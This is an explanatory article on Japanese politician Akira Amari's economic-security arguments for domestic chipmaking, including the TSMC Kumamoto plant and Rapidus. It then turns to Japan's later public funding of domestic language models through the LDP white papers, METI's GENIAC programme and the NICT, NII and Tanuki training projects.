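# Akira Amari on Japanese AI competitiveness, chips and domestic language models

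## Amari's career and his case for economic security, 2020–2021

Akira Amari, born in Kanagawa Prefecture in 1949, is a Japanese politician of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP). He sat in the lower house of parliament from 1983 to 2024 and led the party's campaign for public money to rebuild Japan's chip industry. He argued that a society that runs on data must not depend on other countries for every important chip. Japan has since also begun to fund its own large AI models, through a programme that other people designed and ran. Whether Amari's reasoning about chips also applies to those models depends on exactly what he argued.

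Amari studied political science at Keio University, spent two years at Sony and then worked as secretary to his father, also a member of the lower house. He was labour minister for a year in the late 1990s, and from September 2006 to August 2008 he ran the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which handles industrial policy. Prime Minister Shinzo Abe made him minister for economic revitalisation in December 2012. In that post he negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries.

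Amari resigned from that office on 28 January 2016 over a bribery allegation. AFP's *Japan minister quits over graft claims in blow to PM* reported a weekly magazine's claim that he and his staff had improperly accepted 12 million yen, about $101,000, from a construction firm. According to DW's *Japan's economy minister quits* (2016), he denied taking the money but admitted that some 3 million yen had gone missing through his secretaries' mishaps, and accepted responsibility as their supervisor.

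He never returned to the cabinet, so he worked on economic security from within the LDP, where he could propose laws and budgets but had no ministry to carry them out. Economic security means policy that protects a country from pressure or disruption through trade, supply chains and technology. He chaired the party's tax commission from 2019 and by 2021 also led its group of lawmakers on semiconductors. On 1 October 2021 he became secretary-general, the party's second-ranking post. He lost his constituency in that month's general election, kept a seat through the party list and resigned as secretary-general on 4 November. He lost again in 2024 and left parliament.

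### Models, compute and chips

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a foundation model that learns mainly from text. During training, it predicts a piece of text, and a program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its predictions. After enough rounds, the model can write new text.

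All this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Yutaka Matsuo (2023), an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, estimated for a Japanese government council that training GPT-3 took several hundred zettaFLOP, or several hundred times 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. The American company OpenAI had developed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, three years earlier, in 2020. Matsuo estimated that ABCI, a public computing facility for AI research in Japan, would need about a month to train such a model, which works out at roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second throughout the month.

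Logic semiconductors, or logic chips, process data, while other chips store data, sense or control power. The most important logic chips for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many simple calculations at once. Manufacturers have improved logic chips mainly by making the circuits finer. They label each generation in nanometres, with smaller numbers indicating more advanced chips.

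Models need compute, and compute needs logic chips, but the models, compute and chips can each come from a different country. A Japanese laboratory can train a model on imported GPUs, and all the chips made at a plant in Japan can go into cars and cameras. A new chip plant in Japan removes only one of several dependences. Models also need good Japanese-language data, which Matsuo asked for from sources such as the broadcaster NHK and the National Diet Library.

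### The warning of 2018

Amari dates his campaign to a speech in Washington on 2 May 2018. The transcript, Brookings' *The Future of Trade in U.S.-Japan Relations* (2018), contains his fullest remarks of the period on internet platforms and AI. Speaking through an interpreter, he compared Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon with China's Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Jingdong. He said the Chinese companies had grown up in a market closed to the American companies they were modeled on, and that their government would clear obstacles for them abroad in return for the data they gathered.

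Amari's main example was Alibaba, which had offered to help with the Tokyo Olympics. He expected it to use the Games to spread its payment system in Japan, together with the ride-hailing service Didi. Data on people's purchases and movements would then collect in Alibaba's cloud. If the payment system reached hospitals and insurers, records from Japan's universal health insurance would collect there too. Those records cover some 120 million people, and he considered them the best database of its kind in the world.

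Amari mentioned AI twice. He said Baidu was giving away AI software for steering autonomous vehicles so that countries along China's Belt and Road would come to run on Chinese software as well as Chinese hardware. Later, in the panel discussion, he called information "the source of added value" because AI would analyse it to create new solutions. He described AI as a way to spread a foreign standard or make data valuable, but did not discuss who should build it.

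Some of Amari's evidence was weak. He heard the account of Chinese surveillance from a platform executive who had heard it from another, and he presented much of the Alibaba story as a guess about the company's intentions. Ryan Hass, a former China director at the US National Security Council who sat on the same panel, accepted that Beijing had strategic aims but thought the Belt and Road owed a good deal to domestic problems such as idle capital and surplus steel.

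Amari later changed his proposed remedy. In 2018 he wanted rules that would let data flow both ways across borders and stop governments from forcing companies to keep servers in the country or hand over source code. The TPP already contained such rules, and he wanted the United States back in it. His keynote did not mention chips.

### Autonomy and indispensability

Two years later the emphasis had moved to what Japan itself could make and control. The LDP set up a Strategic Headquarters on the Creation of a New International Order in June 2020, and Amari chaired the work on its proposals. Bloomberg's *Japan Ruling Party Group to Analyze Risks of Chinese Apps* (2020) reported that he led a party group on Chinese software that summer, and that he preferred making users aware of the risks of apps such as TikTok to issuing a "top down" decree. He also wanted a system of security clearances and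 told reporters that without one, Japan could be shut out of research with the United States and Europe, according to KrASIA's *Japanese ruling party pushes for limits on TikTok*.

The headquarters published its main proposal on 16 December 2020. The Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *Recommendations Toward Developing Japan's "Economic Security Strategy"* (2020) define economic security as "ensuring Japan's independence, survival, and prosperity from an economic perspective" and are based on two concepts.

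Strategic autonomy means that Japan can keep daily life and the economy going in any circumstances without depending too heavily on other countries. The party asked the government to identify "strategic core industries", mainly energy, telecommunications, transport, food, medical care, finance, distribution and construction, and to look for the weak points in each. This meant asking how many suppliers there were, whether Japan could stockpile the goods, and whether it could find substitutes in an emergency.

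Strategic indispensability means increasing the number of fields in which the rest of the world cannot do without Japan. It starts from Japan's strengths, and the state plays a smaller role. The party admitted that nobody can predict with much certainty which industries will qualify. It expected private companies to lead and the government to help with standards, intellectual property, export markets and the prevention of technology leaks.

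In Institut Montaigne's *Three Questions to Satoshi Yamada* (2025), Yamada, of the Tokyo think tank the Institute of Geoeconomics, sorts Japan's later chip subsidies into those that serve autonomy and those that serve indispensability. Grants for a logic chip plant owned by JASM, which the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC formed with Sony and Denso, serve autonomy because recipients must keep producing in Japan for more than ten years and respond when supplies run short. Support for Rapidus, a Japanese company developing 2-nanometre logic chips, serves indispensability. Rapidus is the weaker example because it builds on technology from the American company IBM, and a country that learns to make an advanced chip becomes indispensable only if customers cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

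Yamada credits the LDP's proposal with introducing both concepts, but the foreword to Yuzo Murayama's *日本の技術経済安全保障政策* (2020), a report on Japan's technology and economic security, traces "strategic indispensability" to a study group of the PHP Institute, a Japanese think tank. The group put the idea forward in April 2020, and the government included it in its annual economic policy that year. Amari's headquarters added a definition, a list of industries, sixteen policy areas and a demand that a law be passed in 2022.

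The Liberal Democratic Party gave semiconductors their own paragraph in that programme. It called them vital to infrastructure and national security and asked for research, mass-production plants in Japan and cooperation with like-minded countries. It listed AI among the sectors that deserved concentrated investment, alongside quantum technology, the environment, biotechnology and materials. The passages closest to today's debate about AI concern data and the cloud. The party noted that Japan already depended on others in some areas as cloud services spread. It also accepted that the American platforms led in "virtual data", which people generate online, and wanted Japan to make faster use of "real-world data", with its own rules and a market for trading it.

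The party wrote its three questions about stockpiles, substitutes and suppliers for goods and did not apply them to AI models. For models, the answers depend on how a company gets access. If a Japanese company can download a foreign model and run it on its own machines, it has a stockpile of a sort, since the copy keeps working when the supplier stops sending new versions. If the company can reach the model only through a foreign provider's servers, it cannot stockpile it and would need another model that could do the job. In its recommendations, the party also warned against treating any technology as important in itself. It said that a technology's importance shows only in Japan's real economy, and that a technology that matters today may be obsolete tomorrow. By that standard, a national model programme also has to matter to the real economy.

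A second proposal followed in May 2021, timed to influence the government's economic policy for that year. It narrowed the core industries to five: information and communications, energy, transport and maritime logistics, finance, and medical care. *Japan's ambition for an economic security strategy* (Regaud, 2021), a brief for a French defence research institute, recommended the December proposal as an inspiration for France and Europe. *「経済安全保障」の射程* (2021), which introduced a special feature in the Japanese diplomacy journal Gaiko, observed that official documents each defined economic security but shared no common picture of it. The government created a ministerial post for economic security in October 2021, and parliament passed the Economic Security Promotion Act in May 2022, within the party's timetable.

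### The *Gaiko* interview

The same issue of *Gaiko* opened with a long conversation between Amari and Akihiko Tanaka, a scholar of international politics who had sat on the Brookings panel three years earlier. *「戦略的自律性」と「戦略的不可欠性」の確立は急務* (roughly, "Establishing strategic autonomy and strategic indispensability is urgent"; Tanaka, 2021) explains the reasoning behind the two proposals.

Amari began with economic statecraft, the use of economic means to make another country accept one's demands. He thought it was as old as history and cited China's de facto halt to rare earth exports to Japan after a clash near the Senkaku Islands in 2010. Digital transformation had alarmed him more recently. He described it as using data and digital technology to improve people's lives, and expected it to change transport, schools, medicine, energy and industry together. But he said the same systems could serve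 a surveillance state, because watching a billion people works on the same principle as watching ten, and that some government might try it across borders.

Amari extended this argument to chips. He said that digital transformation depends on accumulating data, which in turn depends on semiconductors, and that anyone who hid malicious code in them could damage anything from businesses to the most advanced military systems. That is a reason to know where chips come from, but not by itself a reason for Japan to make them, since a trustworthy foreign supplier would also address the risk. Amari accepted that Japan could not produce everything, and he wanted supply chains among countries with shared values, even at some extra cost to companies.

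He explained the two concepts to Tanaka more bluntly than the party had in print, saying that Japan should overcome its own chokepoints and get hold of other countries'. His example of a chokepoint was the medical mask. Japan had bought most of its medical supplies abroad because they were cheaper, and its hospitals came close to collapse when deliveries stopped during the pandemic. He joked that nobody needed missiles to kill Japan if a mask would do. He thought such chokepoints were easy enough to find and fix, but that indispensability was harder because Japan must first discover promising research and then turn it into products that others need. He pointed to a new government database of research and a 10 trillion yen university fund, and conceded that Japan had a reputation for winning in technology and losing in business.

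Late in the interview, Amari argued for making chips in Japan. Japanese companies had once held more than half of the world chip market, as Tanaka reminded him, but their share was now about 9 per cent. Amari said that Japan absolutely had to avoid a situation in which every major chip was foreign. He also said that Japanese companies led the world in a number of chipmaking machines and materials, and he believed that domestic production would help them keep that lead. He named no comparable Japanese strength in language models.

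Nobody mentions AI by name in the conversation, or the foreign internet platforms that Amari had discussed at length in his 2018 speech. The word "platform" refers only to the research database. This is partly because ChatGPT was still more than a year away, but it means that the case he made in 2021 can be described only as one about data and the chips that handle it.

He was also careful about predictions. The Dutch company ASML had a near monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC was working towards 2 nanometres, but he thought a shift to stacking circuits in layers could produce a new leader almost at once. He therefore argued that the government should start with the digital society it expected and work out which chips that society would need. He said a product was pointless without demand, however good it was, and he was pressing the government to keep studying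 the market.

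## Amari's arguments on chips and AI, 2021–2024

In May 2021 LDP lawmakers formed an association to promote semiconductors, with Amari as its head and former prime minister Abe and finance minister Taro Aso as advisers. That month the party asked for subsidies to attract advanced foreign chipmakers. In June the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a national strategy for chips and the digital industry.

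Kazumi Nishikawa, a METI official who worked on the strategy, described the group's influence to the political scientist Harukata Takenaka in *Japan Plots Semiconductor Comeback* (2023). He said the party's recommendations "made a big difference", because METI could hardly have requested so much money unprompted. He also remembered Abe arguing for action on a completely different scale.

METI had begun moving toward a chip strategy before Amari's group existed. It took up economic security in 2019, and in the summer of 2020 American restrictions on sales to the Chinese company Huawei held up a large part of Japan's chip output. Fires at two Japanese plants and a power failure at a Samsung plant in Texas then showed that accidents could cut supplies too. In March 2021, METI decided to draft its strategy. By Nishikawa's account, the officials had a plan and Amari's group made it politically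 possible to fund it, though he had reason to be polite about politicians who had helped to fund his ministry.

On 7 June 2021, days after METI's announcement, Amari said in an interview carried by The Japan Times that Japan could not build an advanced chip industry alone and had to find a way to cooperate with TSMC. He said the government should be ready to spend trillions of yen to keep up with the United States and Europe. For security reasons, he would accept only allies and "like-minded countries" as partners. He ruled out any Chinese company and called South Korea an "extremely difficult country" with a complicated relationship to China. METI's range of possible partners was a little wider and included Samsung as well as TSMC and Intel.

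Past failures explain the interest in foreign partners. Earlier governments had combined struggling units of Japanese companies into national champions. Of these, the memory chip maker Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and the flat-panel maker Japan Display had gone seven years without a profit. By 2021 Japan still had 84 chip factories, more than any other country, but the most advanced used a 40-nanometre process.

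The first large result was the TSMC plant in Kumamoto, on the southern island of Kyushu, which opened in February 2024. Amari attended the opening. METI granted the plant up to 476 billion yen. It makes logic chips of 12 to 28 nanometres, mainly for Japanese customers such as carmakers and Sony's image sensor business. Nishikawa explained that METI had not asked for finer chips because most buyers of 5-nanometre chips were abroad, so a plant making them in Japan would have exported most of its output. This was the method Amari had recommended to Tanaka, of working out which chips Japan would need before deciding what to make.

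Within three years, the government had budgeted the trillions of yen Amari wanted. METI's budget figures show 774 billion yen for chips in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2021, 1.30 trillion for 2022 and 1.99 trillion for 2023, about 4.1 trillion in all, although the 2023 figure includes money left over in existing funds. *Japan storms back into the chip wars* (2025) put government support at 3.9 trillion yen between early 2020 and early 2024, a larger share of GDP than the United States committed through its chip subsidy law.

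### Makers and receivers

Amari explained his reasoning more fully to The Japan Times on 25 September 2024, in an interview for a special issue on the chip industry in Kyushu. The Japan Times reprinted an edited version in December, with a few more quotations from him.

Amari began by describing how the role of chips had changed. In the late 1980s, Japanese electronics manufacturers made chips in-house as parts for their own products. Chips now operate whole social systems. In other countries, manufacturers' chip divisions split off into independent companies, but Japan was slow to follow.

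In *Japan's New Model of Advanced Chip Manufacture* (2023), Atsuyoshi Koike, now president of Rapidus, recalled an example from his own career. In 2000 he launched Trecenti Technologies, a joint venture between Hitachi and a Taiwanese partner, to make logic chips for other companies. A large American customer wanted Trecenti as its only supplier, on condition that it separate from Hitachi, which competed with the customer. Hitachi refused, and Koike left.

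Amari concluded from this history that Japan could either become an independent supplier of chips or depend on others for "what is essentially running society", as the newspaper paraphrased him. If Japan stayed out of the contest, he said, it would be choosing to be a receiver rather than a maker, and its digital infrastructure would rest almost entirely on foreign technology.

As in his conversation with Tanaka, however, Amari wanted Japan to share the work with a network of trusted countries rather than make everything itself. He expected a larger role in that network to earn Japan more trust and political influence.

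The division into makers and receivers is weaker within a network, because every member makes some products and receives others. Japan already made equipment while importing advanced logic chips. Amari offered no rule for deciding which products Japan must make itself and which it can get from friendly countries. If the test is whether Japan trusts the supplier, Taiwanese or American chips should be acceptable.

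Amari gave a better reason when he said that more than 90 per cent of high-end logic chips pass through the Taiwan Strait and asked what a naval blockade would do to the world. He gave no source for the figure, but the danger does not depend on the shipping route, because one company in Taiwan makes most of the world's high-end chips. Japan could lose its supply even if it trusts that company completely. New plants in Japan would reduce the risk, but so would new plants in the United States or Europe. The example therefore supports spreading production among friendly countries, including Japan, though Amari did not specify how large Japan's share should be.

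Amari applied the same reasoning to older chips. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, he expected China to respond by trying to dominate the supply of less advanced chips. He later said this had happened and called it revenge. Chinese companies might have invested in older chips anyway once they could no longer buy the machines for newer ones, but Japan's exposure is the same whatever the motive. The Kumamoto plant fits this part of his case well because it makes the kind of chips Japanese industry already buys.

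### The case for Rapidus

Rapidus was a much riskier venture. Koike and Tetsuro Higashi, a former head of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, launched the company in August 2022 with investment from eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony. Rapidus planned to mass-produce 2-nanometre logic chips in Hokkaido by 2027.

Amari traced Rapidus to an approach by IBM, which wanted to use advanced chips in its computing services without manufacturing them. He said IBM respected Japanese manufacturing, but existing Japanese companies were reluctant because nobody knew whether mass production was possible. Rapidus then drew up a list of the country's 100 best chip engineers and asked each to join. Most did, and he said those training at IBM's research centre in the United States had impressed their hosts.

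People close to the project disagree about how it started. Amari said IBM had approached the government. Koike said IBM contacted Higashi in the summer of 2020, after which Higashi recruited him and the two men consulted METI. Nishikawa, in *Japan Bets on Rapidus in Chips Race* (2023), flatly denied that METI had created the company and credited its two founders. He had reason to stress this because Japan's earlier national champions had come out of government planning. But even if the founders took the first step, the company and the government were closely tied. Higashi also chaired the panel that drafted METI's chip strategy, and Amari said "we" when he described the recruitment of the engineers.

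Amari told Bloomberg in January 2023 that Japan had declined because individual companies made their development choices separately and the government failed to work well with the American administration of the time (Taipei Times, 2023). That explanation favours coordinated efforts like Rapidus, which has an American partner. The history of Elpida and Japan Display suggests that coordination can also fail, though Rapidus differs from them in using foreign technology and starting as a new company.

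Its technical case depends on a change in the transistor, the tiny switch used to build logic chips. A gate controls the current through each switch. In the FinFET design, which Japan failed to master, the gate covers three sides of the channel that carries the current. In the newer gate-all-around design, the gate surrounds the channel, which gives better control as the parts shrink. Koike argued that a company could skip FinFET because the two designs are entirely different. If FinFET were a necessary step, he said, the project would cost too much and take too long.

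Amari made the same argument in stronger terms. Asked about Japan's chances after so many years away, he cited experts who thought only a tenth of an engineer's experience would carry over to 2-nanometre technology. In the reprint he added that Japan would have no chance of catching up if the new technology built on the old. This is hard to reconcile with his pride in having recruited the country's best engineers, many of them veterans. Rapidus's recruits were at first over 50 on average.

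Nishikawa had a more persuasive answer to the doubters than Amari's claim that experience hardly counts. He pointed out that Japanese and American companies had worked together on the underlying technology in Albany, New York, for some twenty years, so Rapidus was not starting from nothing. Neither argument removes the advantage of TSMC and Samsung, which were developing their own 2-nanometre chips and already had customers for advanced chips.

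In July 2025 Koike announced that Rapidus had produced 2-nanometre transistors on its pilot line, which some had thought unrealistic. It will be harder to make such chips in large numbers with few enough defects to sell them at a profit.

It was also unclear who would buy Rapidus's chips. Japan's largest industries, including carmaking, mostly use older chips, and METI had declined to seek 5-nanometre production in Kumamoto for lack of domestic customers. A 2-nanometre plant seems hard to defend by that reasoning. Koike proposed making medium-sized batches of specialised chips, mainly for AI, for customers who did not want one manufacturer to control the market. Nishikawa gave the example of self-driving cars. A carmaker might need a few hundred thousand advanced chips, too few to justify the design costs that Apple can spread over more than 200 million phones a year. Rapidus therefore hoped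 to make design cheaper and faster, partly with AI, but its prospects still depended on others creating a market for its chips.

### Electricity, surveillance and AI

Amari also wanted advanced chips so that data centres would use less electricity. He said data centres use so much that many countries already risk chronic shortages, and that a society whose hospitals, schools and government offices all run on chips would stop if the power failed. He considered efficient chips a matter of survival rather than environmental policy.

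Amari called for faster miniaturisation, to a hundredth or even a two-hundredth of today's size. Circuits that small would approach the width of an atom, so he may have meant power consumption. He placed his hopes in optical semiconductors, a field in which he said the Japanese telecommunications company NTT was ahead.

More efficient chips use less electricity per calculation, but total use falls only if the number of calculations grows more slowly than efficiency improves, and an AI boom could easily make it grow faster. The argument also provides little reason to make the chips in Japan, since an efficient chip from Taiwan saves as much power in a Japanese data centre as one from Hokkaido. NTT's work is a better reason to invest at home, because in that field Japan might hold a technology that others need.

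Amari ended by warning that biometric systems could now recognise every face in a nation within seconds, and that a society in which everything can be controlled electronically has an "exceptionally high affinity" with dictatorship. He wanted chip suppliers to share a commitment to freedom, democracy and human rights, and democratic countries to set the international standards for semiconductors.

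Amari had worried about digital surveillance since 2018, but chip standards are poorly suited to preventing it. A face recognition system consists of cameras, a database of faces and a model that compares them, and laws govern who may use it. The same chip can run that system or a hospital's scanner. Semiconductor standards could help keep out hidden malicious code, the danger Amari had described to Tanaka, but they would not stop a government from buying chips free of such code and using them to watch its citizens. His warning about surveillance applies more directly to AI models and the data they use, although he did not extend it to them.

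Neither the June 2021 article nor the September interview quotes Amari mentioning AI. The reporter mentions it in the article, and the newspaper lists it in the interview as one of several technologies that need chips. No remarks by him from 2022 to 2024 on ChatGPT, Japanese training data, American platforms, economic growth or labour shortages have been found in the press, though he may have discussed these subjects on his website or in parliament.

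Other people linked advanced chips to AI. Yasutoshi Nishimura, then METI minister, said in an interview published in April 2023 that Japan needed to make advanced chips to excel in AI and autonomous driving. He accepted that Japan had no company like Apple to buy them, but expected demand within five to ten years from sources including services like ChatGPT. Two months later, Nishikawa said that Japan needed its own industrial base in AI and that generative AI would cause an explosion in demand for advanced chips. Both men treated AI mainly as a reason to build chip plants, and neither claimed that the plants would give Japan its own models.

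Amari's reasoning about chips applies only partly to AI models. Models are not shipped by sea, so a blockade could not stop them, but it could cut off new GPUs to run them on. That is a reason to want chip production outside Taiwan and enough compute in Japan. The danger with a foreign model is losing access to it. Amari's remedy for dependence on foreign suppliers was a network of trusted countries, which would leave room for American models as long as Japan trusts the United States. Anyone arguing that Japan must train its own models would have to explain why trust is enough for chipmaking machines from the Netherlands but not for a language model from California.

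### Taxpayers' money and the 2024 defeat

METI awarded Rapidus 70 billion yen in November 2022 and later another 260 billion. In April 2024 the government approved up to 590 billion more, Taipei Times (2024) reported, which brought the total to 920 billion yen for a company that had not yet opened its pilot line. Rapidus chairman Higashi said that Japan was more than a decade behind and would need "enormous money just to catch up", according to Taipei Times (2024).

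Economists differed on the prospects for Japan's chip revival. AMRO (2024), a regional body that monitors East Asian economies, judged that it was going much better than similar plans elsewhere and contrasted the Kumamoto plant with TSMC's delayed one in Arizona. But it saw finance and a shortage of engineers as the main obstacles. Willem Thorbecke, in *Japan's ambitious semiconductor plan*, also doubted that Japan had enough skilled workers and warned that Rapidus's success was not guaranteed.

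Amari did not directly address the burden on taxpayers in either interview. His nearest answer came in 2021, when he said Japan had to spend because its competitors were spending. This argument is fairly convincing for the Kumamoto plant, because TSMC could choose between countries and Japan would have lost the plant if it had not paid enough. Nishikawa said TSMC had calculated that it needed about 400 billion yen to earn as much in Japan as it would at home.

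In the 2024 interview, Amari implied that the state had to take the risk on Rapidus because private companies would not, and that Japan would otherwise remain a receiver. Governments do fund research for this reason. But the companies' reluctance was also evidence that Rapidus might fail, and Amari did not say how much money would be too much or what result would show that the project had failed.

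Nishikawa described a METI system in which Rapidus had to pass a review before each new round of funding. These reviews protect taxpayers only if the government is prepared to stop funding the company. For the first 70 billion yen, Rapidus had to license the chip prototype at a reasonable cost, secure help from ASML and the Belgian research centre Imec with the machines that print the circuits, and produce a concrete plan for a pilot line. Nishikawa expected private finance to take over a larger share as mass production came closer.

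Critics also objected to the purpose of the spending. In February 2025 the Communist lawmaker Kotaro Tatsumi told a parliamentary committee that the government was supporting Rapidus to meet American hopes of using its chips in weapons, according to *JCP Tatsumi* (2025) in Japan Press Weekly, which is sympathetic to his party. Amari had always been open about wanting a supply chain among allies for both economic and military security, though he did not say in the interview that Rapidus would supply the American armed forces.

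Amari lost his seat in the general election of 27 October 2024. The Japan Times reported that his defeat removed one of the chip industry's biggest advocates from parliament as concern grew about the industry's cost to taxpayers. The winner in his Kanagawa district, Sayuri Otsuka of the Constitutional Democratic Party, had campaigned for more support for childcare and nursing care. The LDP and its coalition partner lost their majority nationwide in the same election, so the result in Amari's district is weak evidence of what voters thought about chips.

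The policy continued without Amari. In November the LDP made Daishiro Yamagiwa, another former minister for economic revitalisation, head of the semiconductor group, shortly after Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba pledged more than 10 trillion yen in further support for chips and AI. The government needed opposition votes to pass the law required for that support. Yoshihiro Seki, the group's secretary general, told reporters that people should stop wondering whether Rapidus could win and that "we have to make it succeed and win no matter what," according to Bloomberg's *Japan's LDP Names Former Minister Yamagiwa as Chip Czar*.

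Yamagiwa was as firm in an interview with The Japan Times (2024) that December. He said Rapidus was on course to start its pilot line in April 2025, and that if mass production slipped from 2027 to 2028, "that won't matter to us". A year's delay need not ruin a project of this size, but because the party's leaders on chip policy were promising support in advance, METI's reviewers would have found it hard to halt it at a review.

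## Public support for Japanese models and compute, 2023–2025

The campaign for Japanese AI models started in a different part of the LDP. On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the party's digital policy headquarters set up an AI project team under Masaaki Taira. The team questioned researchers and company executives at seven meetings and prepared a white paper for April. Amari, who was running the semiconductor group at the time, is not on the team's lists of speakers and advisers and has no documented role in its work.

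### The white papers

A late draft of the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー* (2023) reported that many experts agreed Japan could not easily develop a competitive foundation model in the short term with its own resources alone. The draft therefore called for Japanese companies to start by building on foreign models or working with their developers to learn the technology, while the government kept investing in Japan's basic ability to develop such models.

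The team took the same open approach to data. It wanted good Japanese text to go to foreign models as well as domestic ones, because a model trained on little data about Japan would serve Japanese users badly. On compute, it cited research in which models improved sharply once training used between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Few Japanese organisations could afford that, so the team proposed shared national facilities similar to ABCI. It also asked for more support for chip design, the part of its programme closest to Amari's.

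A year later, the LDP's *AI ホワイトペーパー 2024* took a more ambitious tone. It called the team's first paper the "big bang" of Japanese AI and said the government had acted on most of it. Japan, it argued, should now try to catch up with the large American models while also developing smaller ones. The team argued that without the ability to develop AI, Japan would adopt it late, miss the business of supplying it and be unable to understand its risks. It also wanted data centres in Japan, run without too much dependence on other countries. The white paper shares the term "autonomy" with the proposal Amari's headquarters published in 2020, where it was central, but that is poor evidence that he influenced the AI team.

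The government set up an AI Strategy Council in May 2023, with Matsuo as chair, and raised AI-related spending by 44 per cent to 164 billion yen in fiscal 2024. In *生成AIの産業における可能性* (2024), Matsuo told the council that Japan had kept making the best available moves. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he chaired the council and his laboratory received public money to train a model.

### GENIAC

That money came from GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which METI began in February 2024. Companies, universities and research institutes apply with a plan for a foundation model, and the ministry pays part of their compute costs for about six months. METI official Akimoto (2025), in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, counted 53 projects over three rounds.

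| Round | Period | Share paid | Costs covered | Emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–August 2024 | Fixed-sum grants for smaller firms and start-ups; half for large companies | Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure fees | Basic skill in developing models |
| 2 | October 2024–April 2025 | Two-thirds for smaller firms and start-ups; half for large companies | Compute from any provider, and data preparation | Models for practical use |
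| 3 | August 2025–February 2026 | As in round 2 | As in round 2 | Practical use, with trials alongside customers |

The first round was mainly a training exercise for engineers. METI asked recipients to publish what they learned, and more than 300 people gained experience building a model, according to its May 2025 progress report. The ministry also reported that one 100-billion-parameter model trained from scratch had outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese.

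Six months of compute was not enough for the largest models. The National Institute of Informatics (NII) planned to train a model on 1.35 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words). It trained on about 400 billion in the funded period and continued on other machines, according to *オープンかつ日本語に強いGPT-3級大規模言語モデルの構築・事業成果概要*, a summary from NEDO, the agency that handles the grants.

In the second round, METI moved away from general language models. The round's 20 projects included Turing's work on self-driving cars, SyntheticGestalt's on drug discovery and a marine research agency's on climate prediction, as well as models for animation, food companies and tourism. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company, was among the few still working on a large general model. The third round included a model for customer support and another for simultaneous interpreting. METI also paid six organisations to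 assemble data that foreign developers would struggle to get, such as call-centre recordings and robot movements.

The shift makes sense by the standard the LDP set in 2020, that a technology's importance shows in the real economy. A specialised model can succeed with less compute if its developer has better data. But GENIAC aims to support development in Japan, which is less demanding than independence. Some recipients adapted existing models, and in the first round METI's subsidy paid for time on American clouds. The engineers' skills stayed in Japan, but their compute could have come under foreign control.

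### From web pages to a Japanese model

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a public research institute, trained a Japanese model with 208 billion parameters from scratch. Training from scratch starts with random parameters, so everything the model learns comes from data its developer has chosen.

NICT first needed text for training. It had collected 38.1 billion Japanese web pages over many years, but much of the web is useless for this purpose. NICT's *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発* describes how people went through 2.75 million sentences and picked out suitable text. NICT then trained BERT, a small language model, on their choices so that it could make the same selection across all the pages. Removing duplicates left 22.9 terabytes of text.

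In early 2025, NICT trained models of 8 billion and 16 billion parameters on 2.7 terabytes of this text as a test before training a larger model. This took twelve machines 45 to 50 days. In earlier trials, data quality and training settings had often changed the results in unexpected ways, and finding such effects takes less computing on a small model.

The main project ran from April 2025 to March 2026. By then NICT had a second collection, 44.3 terabytes from 70 billion pages. It prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese training data for the 208-billion-parameter model, including AI-generated text from Preferred Networks. NICT's first trial model, finished in May 2023, had 39.7 billion parameters and was trained on 350 gigabytes. NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築* calls the larger model faithful to Japanese culture and identity but gives no test scores to support this.

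A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. NICT gives its data in terabytes, and the number of tokens in a terabyte depends on how a program splits the text, so the rule cannot be applied directly. It works for NII's model, which finished with 172 billion parameters and 2.1 trillion tokens, according to NII's *A Fully Open Large Language Model with Approximately 172 Billion Parameters*:

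6 × (1.72 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

That is about twice the top of the range in the LDP's first white paper.

At this stage a model can continue a text but will not reliably answer a question. Developers then train it on sample instructions with good answers, and often on pairs of answers marked to show which is better. According to its project summary, NII trained LLM-jp-4, a later family of models, on about 11.7 trillion tokens, and then on about 1.3 million instructions and 150,000 such comparisons.

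The alternative is to download a foreign model, such as Meta's Llama, and continue its training on Japanese text. This needs far less data and compute because the model's parameters already hold much grammar, general knowledge and computer code. The Next Platform, in *Japan Gets An LLM Compliments Of Fujitsu And RIKEN* (2024), expected most organisations to choose this method because few have the machines to train a model from scratch. But the developer must accept the foreign company's licence, and cannot inspect all the original training data or be sure that later training has removed its effects.

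NICT chose to train its models from scratch because of the data. Ohtake (2025), in *Research and development of large language models*, argues that foreign models are trained on data containing only a small proportion of Japanese text and that their spread could erode Japan's cultural distinctiveness. Adding Japanese text would address the first problem even if a developer started from Llama, so the stronger reason for starting from scratch is control over all of the training data. NICT still used some foreign technology, since its two rehearsal models had Llama's architecture, though none of its trained parameters.

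### The Tanuki experiment

The Matsuo laboratory at the University of Tokyo tested how well a small model trained from scratch could perform. It recruited graduates of its own course and members of the public, and divided them into seven competing teams. The winning team's model, Tanuki-8B, has about 7.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens, roughly 60 per cent Japanese and 40 per cent English. By the rule above, training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than 3 per cent of the estimate for NII's model.

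The team thought web text was poor preparation for conversation because, for example, an encyclopedia article about Panasonic looks nothing like a user's question about who founded the company. Late in the main training, the team therefore added synthetic text, made by having existing models rewrite the same article as questions and answers, an essay, a news story or an interview. The model's conversation scores rose markedly. *Development of a Large Language Model Emphasizing Japanese Dialogue and Text Generation* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanuki-8B outscored existing Japanese-capable models of around 10 billion parameters.

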